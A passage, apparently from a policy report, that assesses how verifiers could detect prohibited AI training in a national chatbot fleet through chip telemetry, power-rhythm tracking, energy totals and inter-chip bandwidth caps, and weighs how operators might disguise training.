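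Running some known training as a test would not have been an effective safeguard in this case, because the monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of undisguised training, which scores higher than hidden training. The test would have to use training that resembles permitted work about as closely as real hidden training does.

The detector can also fail if training gets into the recordings that teach it what permitted work looks like. When those recordings included 50 windows of training, about four minutes' worth, it no longer flagged any full fine-tuning. An honest mistake can be just as damaging. When Kimpson used idle time to set the threshold but didn't include idle time in the fitting data, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work.

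Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that no training took place while they were recording. They would also have to record on several days, because a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how much access inspectors would need to be sure which code was running. They suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with restricted communications to protect the operator's secrets. A national service that often changed its models would need frequent visits.

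### What each method asks the verifier to trust

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What the operator must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings | The chip, and the software that reports its readings | Regular collection of readings |
| Current probe and classifier | The probe, and examples recorded on other chips | A device on the power cable, and inspections to protect it |
| Current probe and reference | The probe, and the recording of permitted work | The same device, and temporary access to the code |

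Using a chip's built-in readings requires the least equipment, but inspectors have to trust the operator not to tamper with them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the H100 has no tamper-evident record of its use. Anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings. The operator of a national fleet has that control and could replay yesterday's readings from a chatbot while training a model.

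Rahman and Tajdari accept this limit, and their results assume that the operator cannot alter the readings. In practice, the chip would need a protected way to read its sensors and a secret key to sign the results, and the verifier would need proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for follow-up work, acknowledges that an operator could fake the readings and suggests using separate sensors instead.

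Security features on chips have a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Even untampered readings can be incomplete. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the built-in power sensors on the A100 and H100 measure only 25% of the time, so they can miss short events such as an optimizer update. Rahman and Tajdari compared one desktop chip's readings with those of a power meter at the wall socket. The two agreed well for ordinary work, but several disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder, which raised the power used outside the AI chip from about 70–80 watts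 to 180–230. The meter detected this increase, which the chip's own sensors could not.

Monfared and colleagues explore what a verifier could learn without trusting either the chip or its host. The verifier sends the chip difficult calculations at unpredictable times and measures how long the answers take. A slow answer suggests the chip is busy with something else. This could reveal that a supposedly idle chip is in use, but the example fleet's chips would mostly be busy with lawful serving, so a slow answer would not by itself indicate training.

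A current probe is outside the operator's software, so faking its signal means changing what the chip does. The verifier still has to know that the probe is on the right cable and that nobody has interfered with it. The operator also has to worry about leaks. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models and, in some cases, users' text. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides should examine a simple, open design, limit what the devices can transmit, and regularly inspect a random sample of them.

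They also expect that accurate monitoring may require one sensor per chip, or 20,000 for the example fleet. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise, and Kimpson did not test a probe that covered several chips.

### Pretraining or only training?

The agreement described earlier forbids large pretraining runs but allows fine-tuning up to a limit. A useful detector would have to tell the two apart, and none of the three experiments tested this.

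Rahman and Tajdari label everything that updates a model "ML training", including small models trained from scratch, fine-tuning of BERT (an older language model), and 42 LoRA runs. Their classifier is supposed to flag all of it. All the training in Gargiulo and Kulp's data is full or LoRA fine-tuning, as is Kimpson's "prohibited" training. Any of these detectors would raise an alarm if a state adapted a model to its own language, which the agreement allows. A high detection rate in these experiments therefore partly reflects how often the detector flags permitted work.

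With Kimpson's method, the state could declare its fine-tuning and the inspectors could add it to the reference so that the detector accepts it, but the detector would then probably accept pretraining too. In his experiment with corrupted references, the detector stopped flagging full fine-tuning once it had learned from a few minutes of full training. Kimpson did not test pretraining, but it has the same steps as full fine-tuning.

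Another one-class experiment had a similar result. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* fitted a detector only to power readings from training Llama models. The detector classified the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, as very similar to Llama training, and classified inference and the training of an image classifier as clearly different. The power signal seems to depend on the kind of model and the kind of calculation, so a reference built from permitted training of one language model might also match prohibited training of another.

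LoRA may be an exception. After Kimpson's detector had learned to accept full training, it still flagged all LoRA windows, so the two leave different traces. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of measured power readings, also shows differences between full fine-tuning, LoRA and a more compressed version called QLoRA. An agreement might use this difference to allow LoRA but not full training. The verifier would then need a detector that accepts LoRA and still flags full training, the reverse of what Kimpson tested. The detector would also have to work despite ordinary changes in equipment and settings. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, the same QLoRA job produces a clearly repeating pattern on an H100 or H200 but a much less regular one on an A100.

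Measurements from larger models give little reason to expect full fine-tuning to produce a distinctive signal. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded the fine-tuning of Llama-2 70B and found the alternation between calculation and communication typical of ordinary training.

*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, another LessWrong post, proposes that publicly funded computing centres publish labelled readings from their own work. Its leading candidate is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, where researchers train the open model Apertus. If such a centre recorded both pretraining and fine-tuning on the same machines, researchers could test directly whether the readings still differ when the hardware is the same.

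The agreement also distinguishes runs by size, which measurements on a single chip cannot reveal. One H100 would need about 79 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a forbidden run must use many chips. *FLOP around and find out* tries to estimate the FLOP of a training run from physical measurements, which would help if the estimates could be added up across chips. At the speed assumed for the example fleet, the fine-tuning limit of 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 70,000 chip-hours, and the pretraining ceiling to about 700,000. A verifier who found 700,000 chip-hours of training in a month would still have to work out which chips had been working together, because ten separate fine-tuning runs at the permitted limit would use the same number of chip-hours.

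## What does a whole data centre's power use reveal?

Measuring every chip in the example fleet could take 20,000 sensors. A few meters on a data centre's main supply cables would be much cheaper, and the operator's software could not alter their readings. A verifier could use them to look for the regular rise and fall in power that a large training run causes. It could also compare the site's total energy use with the declared work.

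### Why training has a rhythm

Power use rises and falls with each training step because all the chips pause together to exchange gradients. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. During pretraining, different chips reach their power peaks only milliseconds apart. These gaps are too small to blur a cycle lasting about a second, so the swings of thousands of chips add up.

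These swings can be very large. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power can fall by 80% when it pauses its calculations to communicate with other chips, and that a job on 50,000 chips might alternate between 35 and 7 megawatts. When a job runs on a single chip, the swings almost disappear because the chip never has to wait for others. Kimpson and colleagues found a variation of only a few watts in an A100 drawing about 370 watts. A meter that covers many chips may therefore detect this signal better than a sensor on one.

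Some evidence suggests that the rhythm reaches the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, an American utility, that contained a cycle that repeated about 0.4 times per second. The cycle came from the data centres' workload, though it looked at first like a fault in the grid's stability.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

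The length of a training step changes during a run, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead use Viterbi tracking, a method developed for sonar and later used to search for gravitational waves.

The tracker takes five minutes of power readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and divides each result by the frame's median. The logarithm of that ratio is the contrast. The tracker then looks for the best path through the frames, picking one frequency in each:

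score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

A training rhythm scores highly because it stays strong while its frequency changes gradually. Serving can also produce a strong variation in one frame, but that variation rarely continues at a nearby frequency in the next. The tracker reports training if the best score is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

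In simulated data centres where either a training run or a serving job took 90% of the computing power, the tracker detected every training run when the drift was moderate and 96% when it was extreme. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of training runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Data centres' existing records may be too coarse. In Meta's cluster, for example, the racks' power supplies average their readings over a second and log them every few seconds. A verifier would probably have to install its own meters, but these could be fairly simple.

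### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. In 43 of these, the tracker still detected at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. Disguises that made the chips wait slowed training a lot. One such disguise hid 24% of recordings but made training take 2.6 times as long.

Only one disguise hid more than half of the recordings. It varied the amount of work greatly from one training step to the next. This keeps the chips busy, but the model learns less from the same data. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to change the weights, but doubling the batch less than doubles the progress. The researchers measured this loss of efficiency by training a small, 30-million-parameter language model.

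They also tested how many disguised runs a verifier would catch by watching for a day. Their test combines evidence from successive recordings and raises an alarm when the total is strong enough. It raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

| Version of the disguise | Five-minute recordings hidden | Runs caught | Extra compute to train the model equally well |
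|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 68% in an hour, all within six hours | 267% |
| Second | 73% | 44% in an hour, 87% in a day | 93% |

The second version is cheaper and harder to detect, so a well-informed operator would choose it. Retuning the training software reduced its cost to 81%. Watching for longer would not help much, because the test would keep missing nearly all the runs it missed on the first day.

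With a 93% time overhead, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the whole example fleet would take 68 hours instead of 35, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 280 days instead of 145. An extra 33 hours would hardly matter to a state, but an extra 135 days or so might deter an operator in a close race. The overhead could also be quite different for a model thousands of times larger than the one tested.

### How realistic are the simulations?

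All these detection rates come from simulated power readings. The model of training power comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Ko and Zhu based it on published measurements but could not check it against a whole data centre because operators keep such data private. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of serving power themselves and have not compared it with real measurements.

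Real serving might be easier to distinguish from training than simulated serving is, because the simulation treats the main serving job as a single system whose fluctuations all happen together. If the example fleet were divided into groups of 16 chips, it would have 1,250 groups. Independent fluctuations would add up to only about 35 times those of one group (the square root of 1,250), whereas synchronised training swings would add up to 1,250 times. However, *LLM-PowerTrace* shows that steady serving can also have a rhythm. If a server always handles the same number of similar requests, they tend to finish together and be replaced together. This is more likely with bulk jobs than with a public chatbot.

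The tracker may also be searching the wrong frequencies for the largest runs. Llama 3.1-405B took 6.2 seconds per training step, or 0.16 cycles per second, which is below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per step. In the power recording that Jensen and colleagues use to test their equipment, the deepest dips come 22 seconds apart. Some faster variations within a slow cycle might still fall in the tracker's range, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

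In the simulations, the forbidden run uses most of the data centre's power, but a real one could use much less. A run on 2,000 chips of the example fleet would use about a tenth. Kimpson and colleagues did reduce the main run's share to as little as 20% and still detected it every time, but they gave the rest of the power to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, so the tracker may have been detecting those. Their result therefore does not show that the tracker could find a small training run among a large amount of serving.

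Putting a meter on each main switchboard would help. Meta's main switchboards each handle about 3 megawatts. If each chip in the example fleet uses 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the fleet needs eight such switchboards, each supplying 2,500 chips. A run on 2,000 neighbouring chips would then account for most of the power measured by one meter. If each meter had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, the verifier could expect about three false alarms a year across all eight.

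### When permitted work has the same rhythm

The tracker detects a rhythm in power use whether or not training causes it. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that did not involve training a model, including a regular stream of requests to a chatbot and the cycling of a chip's power controller. Three more elaborate detectors misclassified at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. A verifier could learn which rhythms a site's equipment normally produces, but the operator could then make a training run's rhythm match one of them.

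Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for the agreement considered here. In the simulated data centres without a large training run, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs together used only a tenth of the computing power, so the 1% false-alarm rate does not apply to a site where permitted fine-tuning is the main load. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also detect permitted fine-tuning. The slower rhythm in their model of fine-tuning, 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second, overlaps with the 0.5 to 1.5 they use for training, and an operator could change the rhythm by changing the batch size.

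The verifier can learn something about the size of a run from how long the signal lasts. If a rhythm continued across the whole example fleet for a day and a half, no single permitted fine-tuning job could explain it, since the largest takes 3.5 hours. But ten such jobs in a row could, and an operator could stop and restart a forbidden run to make it look like ten jobs.

As a partial solution, the operator could declare in advance when each fine-tuning job will run and on which chips. The meters could then show whether a training rhythm appears at any other time or place. The verifier would still need another way to check that each declared job was really fine-tuning.

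### Batteries and power smoothing

Power swings can damage generators and other grid equipment, so utilities have begun to limit them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, another American utility, limits variation to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. Based on the figures in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, I estimate that the main cycle would have an amplitude of about 5 megawatts for the example fleet and 25 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The larger cluster would need smoothing to meet Southern Company's limit, but the example fleet might not.

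Meta smooths its power with software that gives the chips dummy calculations during pauses in training. Ardestani and colleagues report that this completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power use and reduced performance by less than 3%. If the software also defeated the tracker, the overhead of hiding a run would be far lower than the 93% in the table.

Smoothing might not defeat the tracker. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar way of filling the pauses, and the tracker still detected every run. A variation too small to trouble the grid could still be large enough to detect. Running the tracker on power readings from Meta's smoothed cluster would show whether it still works there. Smoothing would also keep power use high all night, which would look odd at a site that supposedly served the public.

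Batteries can remove the power swings without affecting the chips. Jensen and colleagues' prototype fits between a rack and its power supply and spreads a sudden 80% change in power over 30 seconds or more. A companion paper, *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the parts for a 10-kilowatt unit cost $3,500. The example fleet would need 2,400 units, costing about $8 million, or a little over 1% of the price of its chips.

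A large battery for the whole site may leave more of the signal. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes smoothing the load well with such batteries as an unsolved control problem. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, removing half of the variation around one frequency hardly affected detection, but removing at least 90% near the middle of the tracker's range reduced detection to between 45% and 63%.

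The verifier could avoid this problem by putting its meter between the battery and the chips. It could also measure the battery, which must charge and discharge in time with the training steps to keep the site's power steady. If every rack had its own battery, the verifier would need a meter in each rack. At 16 H100s per rack, the example fleet would need 1,250 meters instead of eight. Moving the meters would not help against dummy calculations, because the chips would draw steady power.

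### How much energy a forbidden run uses

An H100 training at 40% of its peak speed performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the run uses 8.3 gigawatt-hours. The whole fleet would use 210 gigawatt-hours in a year at the same power per chip.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Energy used (GWh) | Share of the fleet's maximum yearly use |
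|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 10^25 | 8.3 | 4% |
| 10^26 | 83 | 40% |

A 10^25 training run uses 8 gigawatt-hours, but it would add less than that to the annual electricity bill because the chips would have used some energy anyway. An eight-chip server draws roughly 7.5 kilowatts in training and 5 in serving. If the run replaced ordinary serving, the bill would rise by about 2 gigawatt-hours, or 1% of the yearly maximum.

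Normal changes in energy use could easily be larger than the forbidden run's consumption. Nowicka reports that clusters shared by many clients typically use only 30–40% of their computing capacity, so a popular new service could add far more than 1%. The energy used for cooling also varies with the weather. Meta's plans allow about a tenth of a switchboard's power for cooling, which would be 21 gigawatt-hours a year for the example fleet. A 10% change in that amount would equal the energy used by the forbidden run.

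A run's energy use also depends on the type of chip. Ardestani and colleagues' planning figures imply about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, slightly more than assumed here. They also show that the GB200 does about twice as much work per watt as the H100, so the same run on GB200s would use roughly half the energy.

Hourly readings would be more useful than an annual bill. A 35-hour run on the whole fleet would keep power high through the night, when demand for a chatbot is usually low. But permitted fine-tuning and bulk jobs could do the same.

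### Hiding extra work within the total

Even if the verifier knows exactly what work the operator declared and has an accurate energy reading, it cannot work out the number of operations by dividing that reading by a fixed energy per operation, because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an A100. The lowest figure was for multiplying zeros in an 8-bit format and the highest was for 32-bit numbers. The data and the chip's clock speed also affect the energy used.

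An operator could do the declared work more cheaply than the verifier expects and spend the saved energy on something else. The most that could escape notice is:

hidden operations = (declared operations × range of possible energy per declared operation + uncertainty in the energy used for everything else) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The researchers calculated that, even if the verifier knew the number format of the declared work, the operator might hide up to 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could perform in that format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use a faster format. If the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, as pretraining usually does, the limit would be 0.66. In a test, the researchers reached 0.41 without increasing the energy reading, but with 8-bit calculations, which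 would not suit pretraining.

The verifier could reduce the limit to 0.059 only if it reran the declared work on its own chips, knew the clock speed of the operator's chips, and assumed that the hidden work resembled real AI calculations. No available method can reliably provide the clock speed.

If the same fraction applied to the example fleet, the operator could still hide about 10^23 operations a day. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take ten days, one of 10^25 about 100 days, and one of 10^26 nearly three years. Energy readings might therefore help enforce a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, but not the draft agreement's much lower one.

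### Thermal images from satellites

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so a thermal image gives a rough estimate of its total power. This estimate has the same limits as an energy reading, and it also depends on the weather and the cooling system. Evaporative cooling, for instance, carries away much of the heat in water vapour without heating the building's surface.

Satellites also pass too rarely to follow a short run or detect a one-second rhythm. Together, the two Landsat satellites that take thermal images cover the same place about once every eight days, so a 35-hour run could easily fall between passes. Each pixel in their thermal images is about 100 metres wide, so one pixel can cover a large part of a data hall. These images could help show that a supposedly closed site is running, but not what its chips are doing.

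### Where energy readings can help

Energy readings are more useful for checking that chips are idle. Suppose the operator declares that 2,000 H100s are idle but secretly trains on them for two weeks. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* puts an H100's power at about 100 watts when idle and 700 at full load, so the chips would draw up to 1.2 megawatts more than declared. A meter on their switchboard could easily detect this if all 2,000 were in one place and the other chips there were also idle. If the other chips were serving users, the verifier would have to separate the extra power from changes in user demand.

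A low enough energy total can also rule out a very large run. At the efficiency assumed here, a 10^26 run would need 83 gigawatt-hours, so the example fleet could not have completed one in a year when it used only 50. It could still have completed a run of 10^24 or even 10^25.

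## Does traffic between chips give training away?

A large training run needs a fast network between its chips, whereas separate copies of a chatbot can run with almost no traffic between them. A verifier could measure this traffic, or limit it so tightly that large training runs become impractically slow. Neither method requires reading users' text.

### Why training needs so much more traffic

The example fleet would run many copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. During training, the groups have to average their gradients to keep the copies identical. There is one gradient for every weight, so each exchange is as large as the model. When the fleet is serving users, the weights stay fixed and the copies can answer separate questions without exchanging data.

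Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes as 16-bit numbers. In each training step, a group of chips holding one copy of the model sends that much data and receives the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, or very roughly 10^11. For serving, they assume a group of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

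72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic between groups as serving. The estimates are imprecise, but the gap would still be very large if either were off by a factor of ten.

The example fleet might need even less. If twenty million people each used 2,000 tokens a day, the text for the whole country would average about 2 megabytes per second. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay, reaches a similarly low figure from Google's traffic. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month and had chips equivalent to roughly 3 million H100s, so a rack equivalent to 100 H100s handled about 20 kilobytes per second on average. Racks serving users must have handled more, because this average includes all of Google's chips.

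### Watching traffic or capping it

The verifier can watch traffic by counting the bytes that leave each group of chips and raising an alarm when there are too many. Inspectors then have to find out why, and a short training run may be over before they arrive. The verifier can also cap traffic by installing equipment that cannot send data faster than an agreed limit. This slows down training across groups even if nobody notices the training. But a cap that is too low harms an honest operator more than a false alarm does, because it slows the chatbot until someone raises the limit, whereas inspectors can dismiss a false alarm.

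Both methods need only the amount and rate of traffic. Network taps also record its content for inspectors to check, but Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved engineering problems in tapping the fast links between chips.

The verifier has to cover every network that connects the chips. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard Nvidia design with two such networks. Each chip has its own connection to a back-end network, which carries data between chips at 50 gigabytes per second. Each eight-chip server also has a connection of up to 50 gigabytes per second to a separate front-end network, which it uses to load data and saved models.

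### From fixed sets to capped racks

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea of limiting connections between chips. Under their "Fixed Set" proposal, manufacturers would build chips into small groups with fast internal links and no easy way to connect to other groups. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists a similar measure among possible safeguards for exported chips. Such a measure would not affect chips already in use.

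Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to existing chips by putting the limit in the network equipment, where inspectors and cameras could check it. They proposed pods of 128 chips with fast links inside and very slow ones outside. Training Llama 3.1-405B produces 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send 131 gigabytes per second. Serving the model would need at most 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

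They then allowed for low-communication training by assuming that exchanges could be 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller, which would reduce the required bandwidth to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggested a cap of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second to slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold.

An operator could also divide the layers of one very deep model among the pods. The pods would then exchange activations instead of complete sets of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a run under their cap could process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the operator could compress the activations a hundredfold. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B at 2.6 million tokens per second.

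AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, includes removing the back-end network. This would not be enough by itself, because the 16 servers in a 128-chip pod could together send up to 800 gigabytes per second over the front-end network. At that rate, the gradients of Llama 3.1-405B could leave the pod in about a second. The front-end network therefore needs a cap too. One suggested cap is about 10 megabytes per second per rack, seven times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for serving.

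*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by Lucid Computing, proposes the loosest cap, 125 megabytes per second for a rack of 72 chips, to leave room for services that handle many images. The company is developing the technology.

| Proposal | Size of group | Cap on traffic leaving the group | Time to send Llama 3.1-405B's gradients once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | Rack equivalent to about 100 H100s | 100 KB/s | 94 days |
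| Scher and Thiergart | 128 chips | 125 KB/s | 75 days |
| Back-end network removed, front-end capped | One rack | 10 MB/s | 22.5 hours |
| Lucid Computing | 72 chips | 125 MB/s | 1.8 hours |

Even the loosest cap would make ordinary training across groups about a thousand times slower, because an exchange that should fit into a six-second step would take nearly two hours. But if low-communication training needs 13 megabytes per second, as Scher and Thiergart assumed, a cap of 10 megabytes per second would barely slow it, and Lucid Computing's cap would not slow it at all.

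Lucid Computing's design relies on two further obstacles. Each pod would have too little memory to train a model much larger than the one it serves, and a router would send requests to pods at random, making it hard for one pod to reach another. The company estimates that training would take at least 350 times as long. That estimate applies only to a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the model the pods are meant to serve. It comes from an analysis by an AI system, and the company has not yet built the design.

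Governments have limited the speed of chip links before, with poor results. *Where the Chips Fall*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that American export controls relied too heavily on interconnect speed. Manufacturers could understate the speed of a chip's links or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change, and buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained that model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links. But the H800's links still carried hundreds of gigabytes per second, thousands of times more than any cap in the table. A treaty verifier could also inspect the installed equipment instead of relying on the manufacturer's specifications.

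### What the 2026 prototype showed

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a working test of the method. They used two servers, each with two A100 chips, joined by an ordinary Ethernet link. A program on each server counted the traffic and reported it every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages.

They trained two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3.7 billion, and served Llama 2 70B, an image generator and a video generator.

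| Work | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s, with almost nothing between them |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s |

In the low-communication test, the servers trained separately for 500 steps before each exchange. This reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the data rate during each burst was still at least 15,000 times the rate for text. An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second easily detected the bursts.

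A hard cap at the same level would have been less decisive. At 1 megabyte per second, the low-communication run would have needed 28 hours to move its 100 gigabytes, about 20 times as long as the roughly hour and a half that ordinary training took to move 10 terabytes. That would be a serious delay, but well short of the hundredfold slowdown Scher and Thiergart wanted. The prototype is therefore better evidence that a verifier can detect low-communication training than that a cap can prevent it.

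The images came close to the limit even though the service received only one request every two seconds. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a 72-chip rack would produce peaks of about 25 megabytes per second, more than the suggested 10. The verifier could set a higher cap for racks that generate images, but those racks could then exchange gradients faster.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their monitor "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's own machines. It can also miss bursts between readings, so they added a second alarm that goes off when a server sends more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. A physical limiter would not depend on periodic readings, and it would be harder to spoof if the operator could not reach it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that limits traffic with separate processors on the network cards. The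 verifier would still have to make sure the chips had no other connection, such as a hidden radio. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

Loading a model also exceeded the limit. Llama 2 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so loading it at 1 megabyte per second would take 39 hours. Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. But a set of gradients is as large as a set of weights and could pass through in the same period, so the verifier would need to know what was sent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending weights through a server that the verifier trusts to check that they belong to an approved model. They also note that loading sends data in only one direction, whereas training sends it in both.

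### Serving systems that need fast links

The served version of Llama 2 70B fit on one server, so the link between the servers had to carry only requests and answers. Many larger models do not fit on one server, and developers often spread a model over more chips than it needs to make serving cheaper.

DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, most of them in blocks called experts. Each token uses only a few experts, which sit on different chips, so the chips must send every token's activations to the chips that hold its experts at each layer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), processing prompts takes a group of at least 32 chips, which exchange this data by the same method as in training. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) puts the group that generates the answers at 320 chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes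 a more closely connected system that places each of DeepSeek-R1's 256 main experts on a separate processor.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this traffic limits DeepSeek-V3's speed. When a chip handles 32 tokens at a time, it exchanges about 6 megabytes per layer, which takes 121 microseconds on a 50-gigabyte-per-second link. The model has 61 layers and two batches take turns, so each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds and a user gets at most 67 tokens per second. Links of 900 gigabytes per second would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200 tokens per second.

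In that calculation, serving keeps every chip's 50-gigabyte-per-second link busy. The gradient traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated for training averages less than 4 gigabytes per second per chip across 72 chips. A meter inside the serving group could record more traffic from lawful serving than from training's gradients. Real systems also spend time on other calculations, so their links are less busy, but *Communicate the Change* (2026) found that bandwidth still limits exchanges between chips when a model processes long prompts or serves many users at once.

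Capping traffic between chips within a DeepSeek-V3 serving group would make the service unusable. Even at 10 megabytes per second per chip, the model would take more than a minute to produce each token. The verifier therefore has to cap only the traffic entering and leaving the whole group, which means allowing pods of 320 chips or asking the operator to change its software. Smaller pods are possible, since *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* describes a model designed for efficient serving on 32 chips. But an operator committed to DeepSeek-V3 might reasonably object to replacing its model to suit the verifier.

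Some systems also send a prompt's cached context, called the KV cache, from the group of chips that processes the prompt to another group that writes the answer. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) puts the cache for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens at 1.3 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B, 0.27 for models like Kimi K2 and 0.12 for Qwen3.5-397B. At 10 megabytes per second, these transfers would take 130, 27 and 12 seconds, and each rack could make only one at a time.

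Caches are getting smaller, but this may not help much. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how fast an eight-chip server produces cached context from 32,000-token prompts. One conventional model produced 7.5 gigabytes per second. Four newer models with smaller caches produced between 0.3 and 1 gigabyte per second, which is still at least 30 times the suggested cap for an entire rack. Smaller caches also give operators a reason to move them further, and the paper proposes sending them between data centres.

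The operator could avoid these transfers by processing each prompt and writing its answer in the same pod, but this would be somewhat less efficient. In Moonshot's case study, separate clusters with different chips did about 15% more work for the same money, a gain that a tight cap would rule out. Lucid Computing's random router would reduce efficiency further, because each message in a conversation might go to a different pod, which would have to process the whole conversation again. These losses seem bearable for a state that wants the agreement to work, but they would affect the whole national service.

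### What happens to permitted fine-tuning

Both of the prototype's "violating" training runs were fine-tuning jobs that updated all of an existing model's weights. The agreement described earlier would allow them, because four A100s at peak speed would need about two and a half years to reach the fine-tuning limit of 10^23 FLOP. The prototype therefore shows that a verifier can distinguish training from serving, but it does not show that a verifier can distinguish forbidden training from permitted training.

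A bandwidth cap that prevents pretraining across pods also prevents full fine-tuning across them, because both exchange the same gradients. Under a cap of 10 megabytes per second, a state fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B for its own language would wait 22.5 hours for each exchange.

It could still fine-tune the model inside one pod, where the links are fast. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1-405B usually takes 6.5 terabytes of memory, plus room for activations, and a pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes. But forbidden training could also fit inside a pod. A model with 90 billion parameters trained on 1.85 trillion tokens reaches the pretraining ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and its weights, gradients and optimizer running averages take up only 1.4 terabytes.

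| Size of pod | Largest permitted fine-tuning job (10^23 FLOP) | Pretraining run at the ceiling (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | 90 days | 2.5 years |
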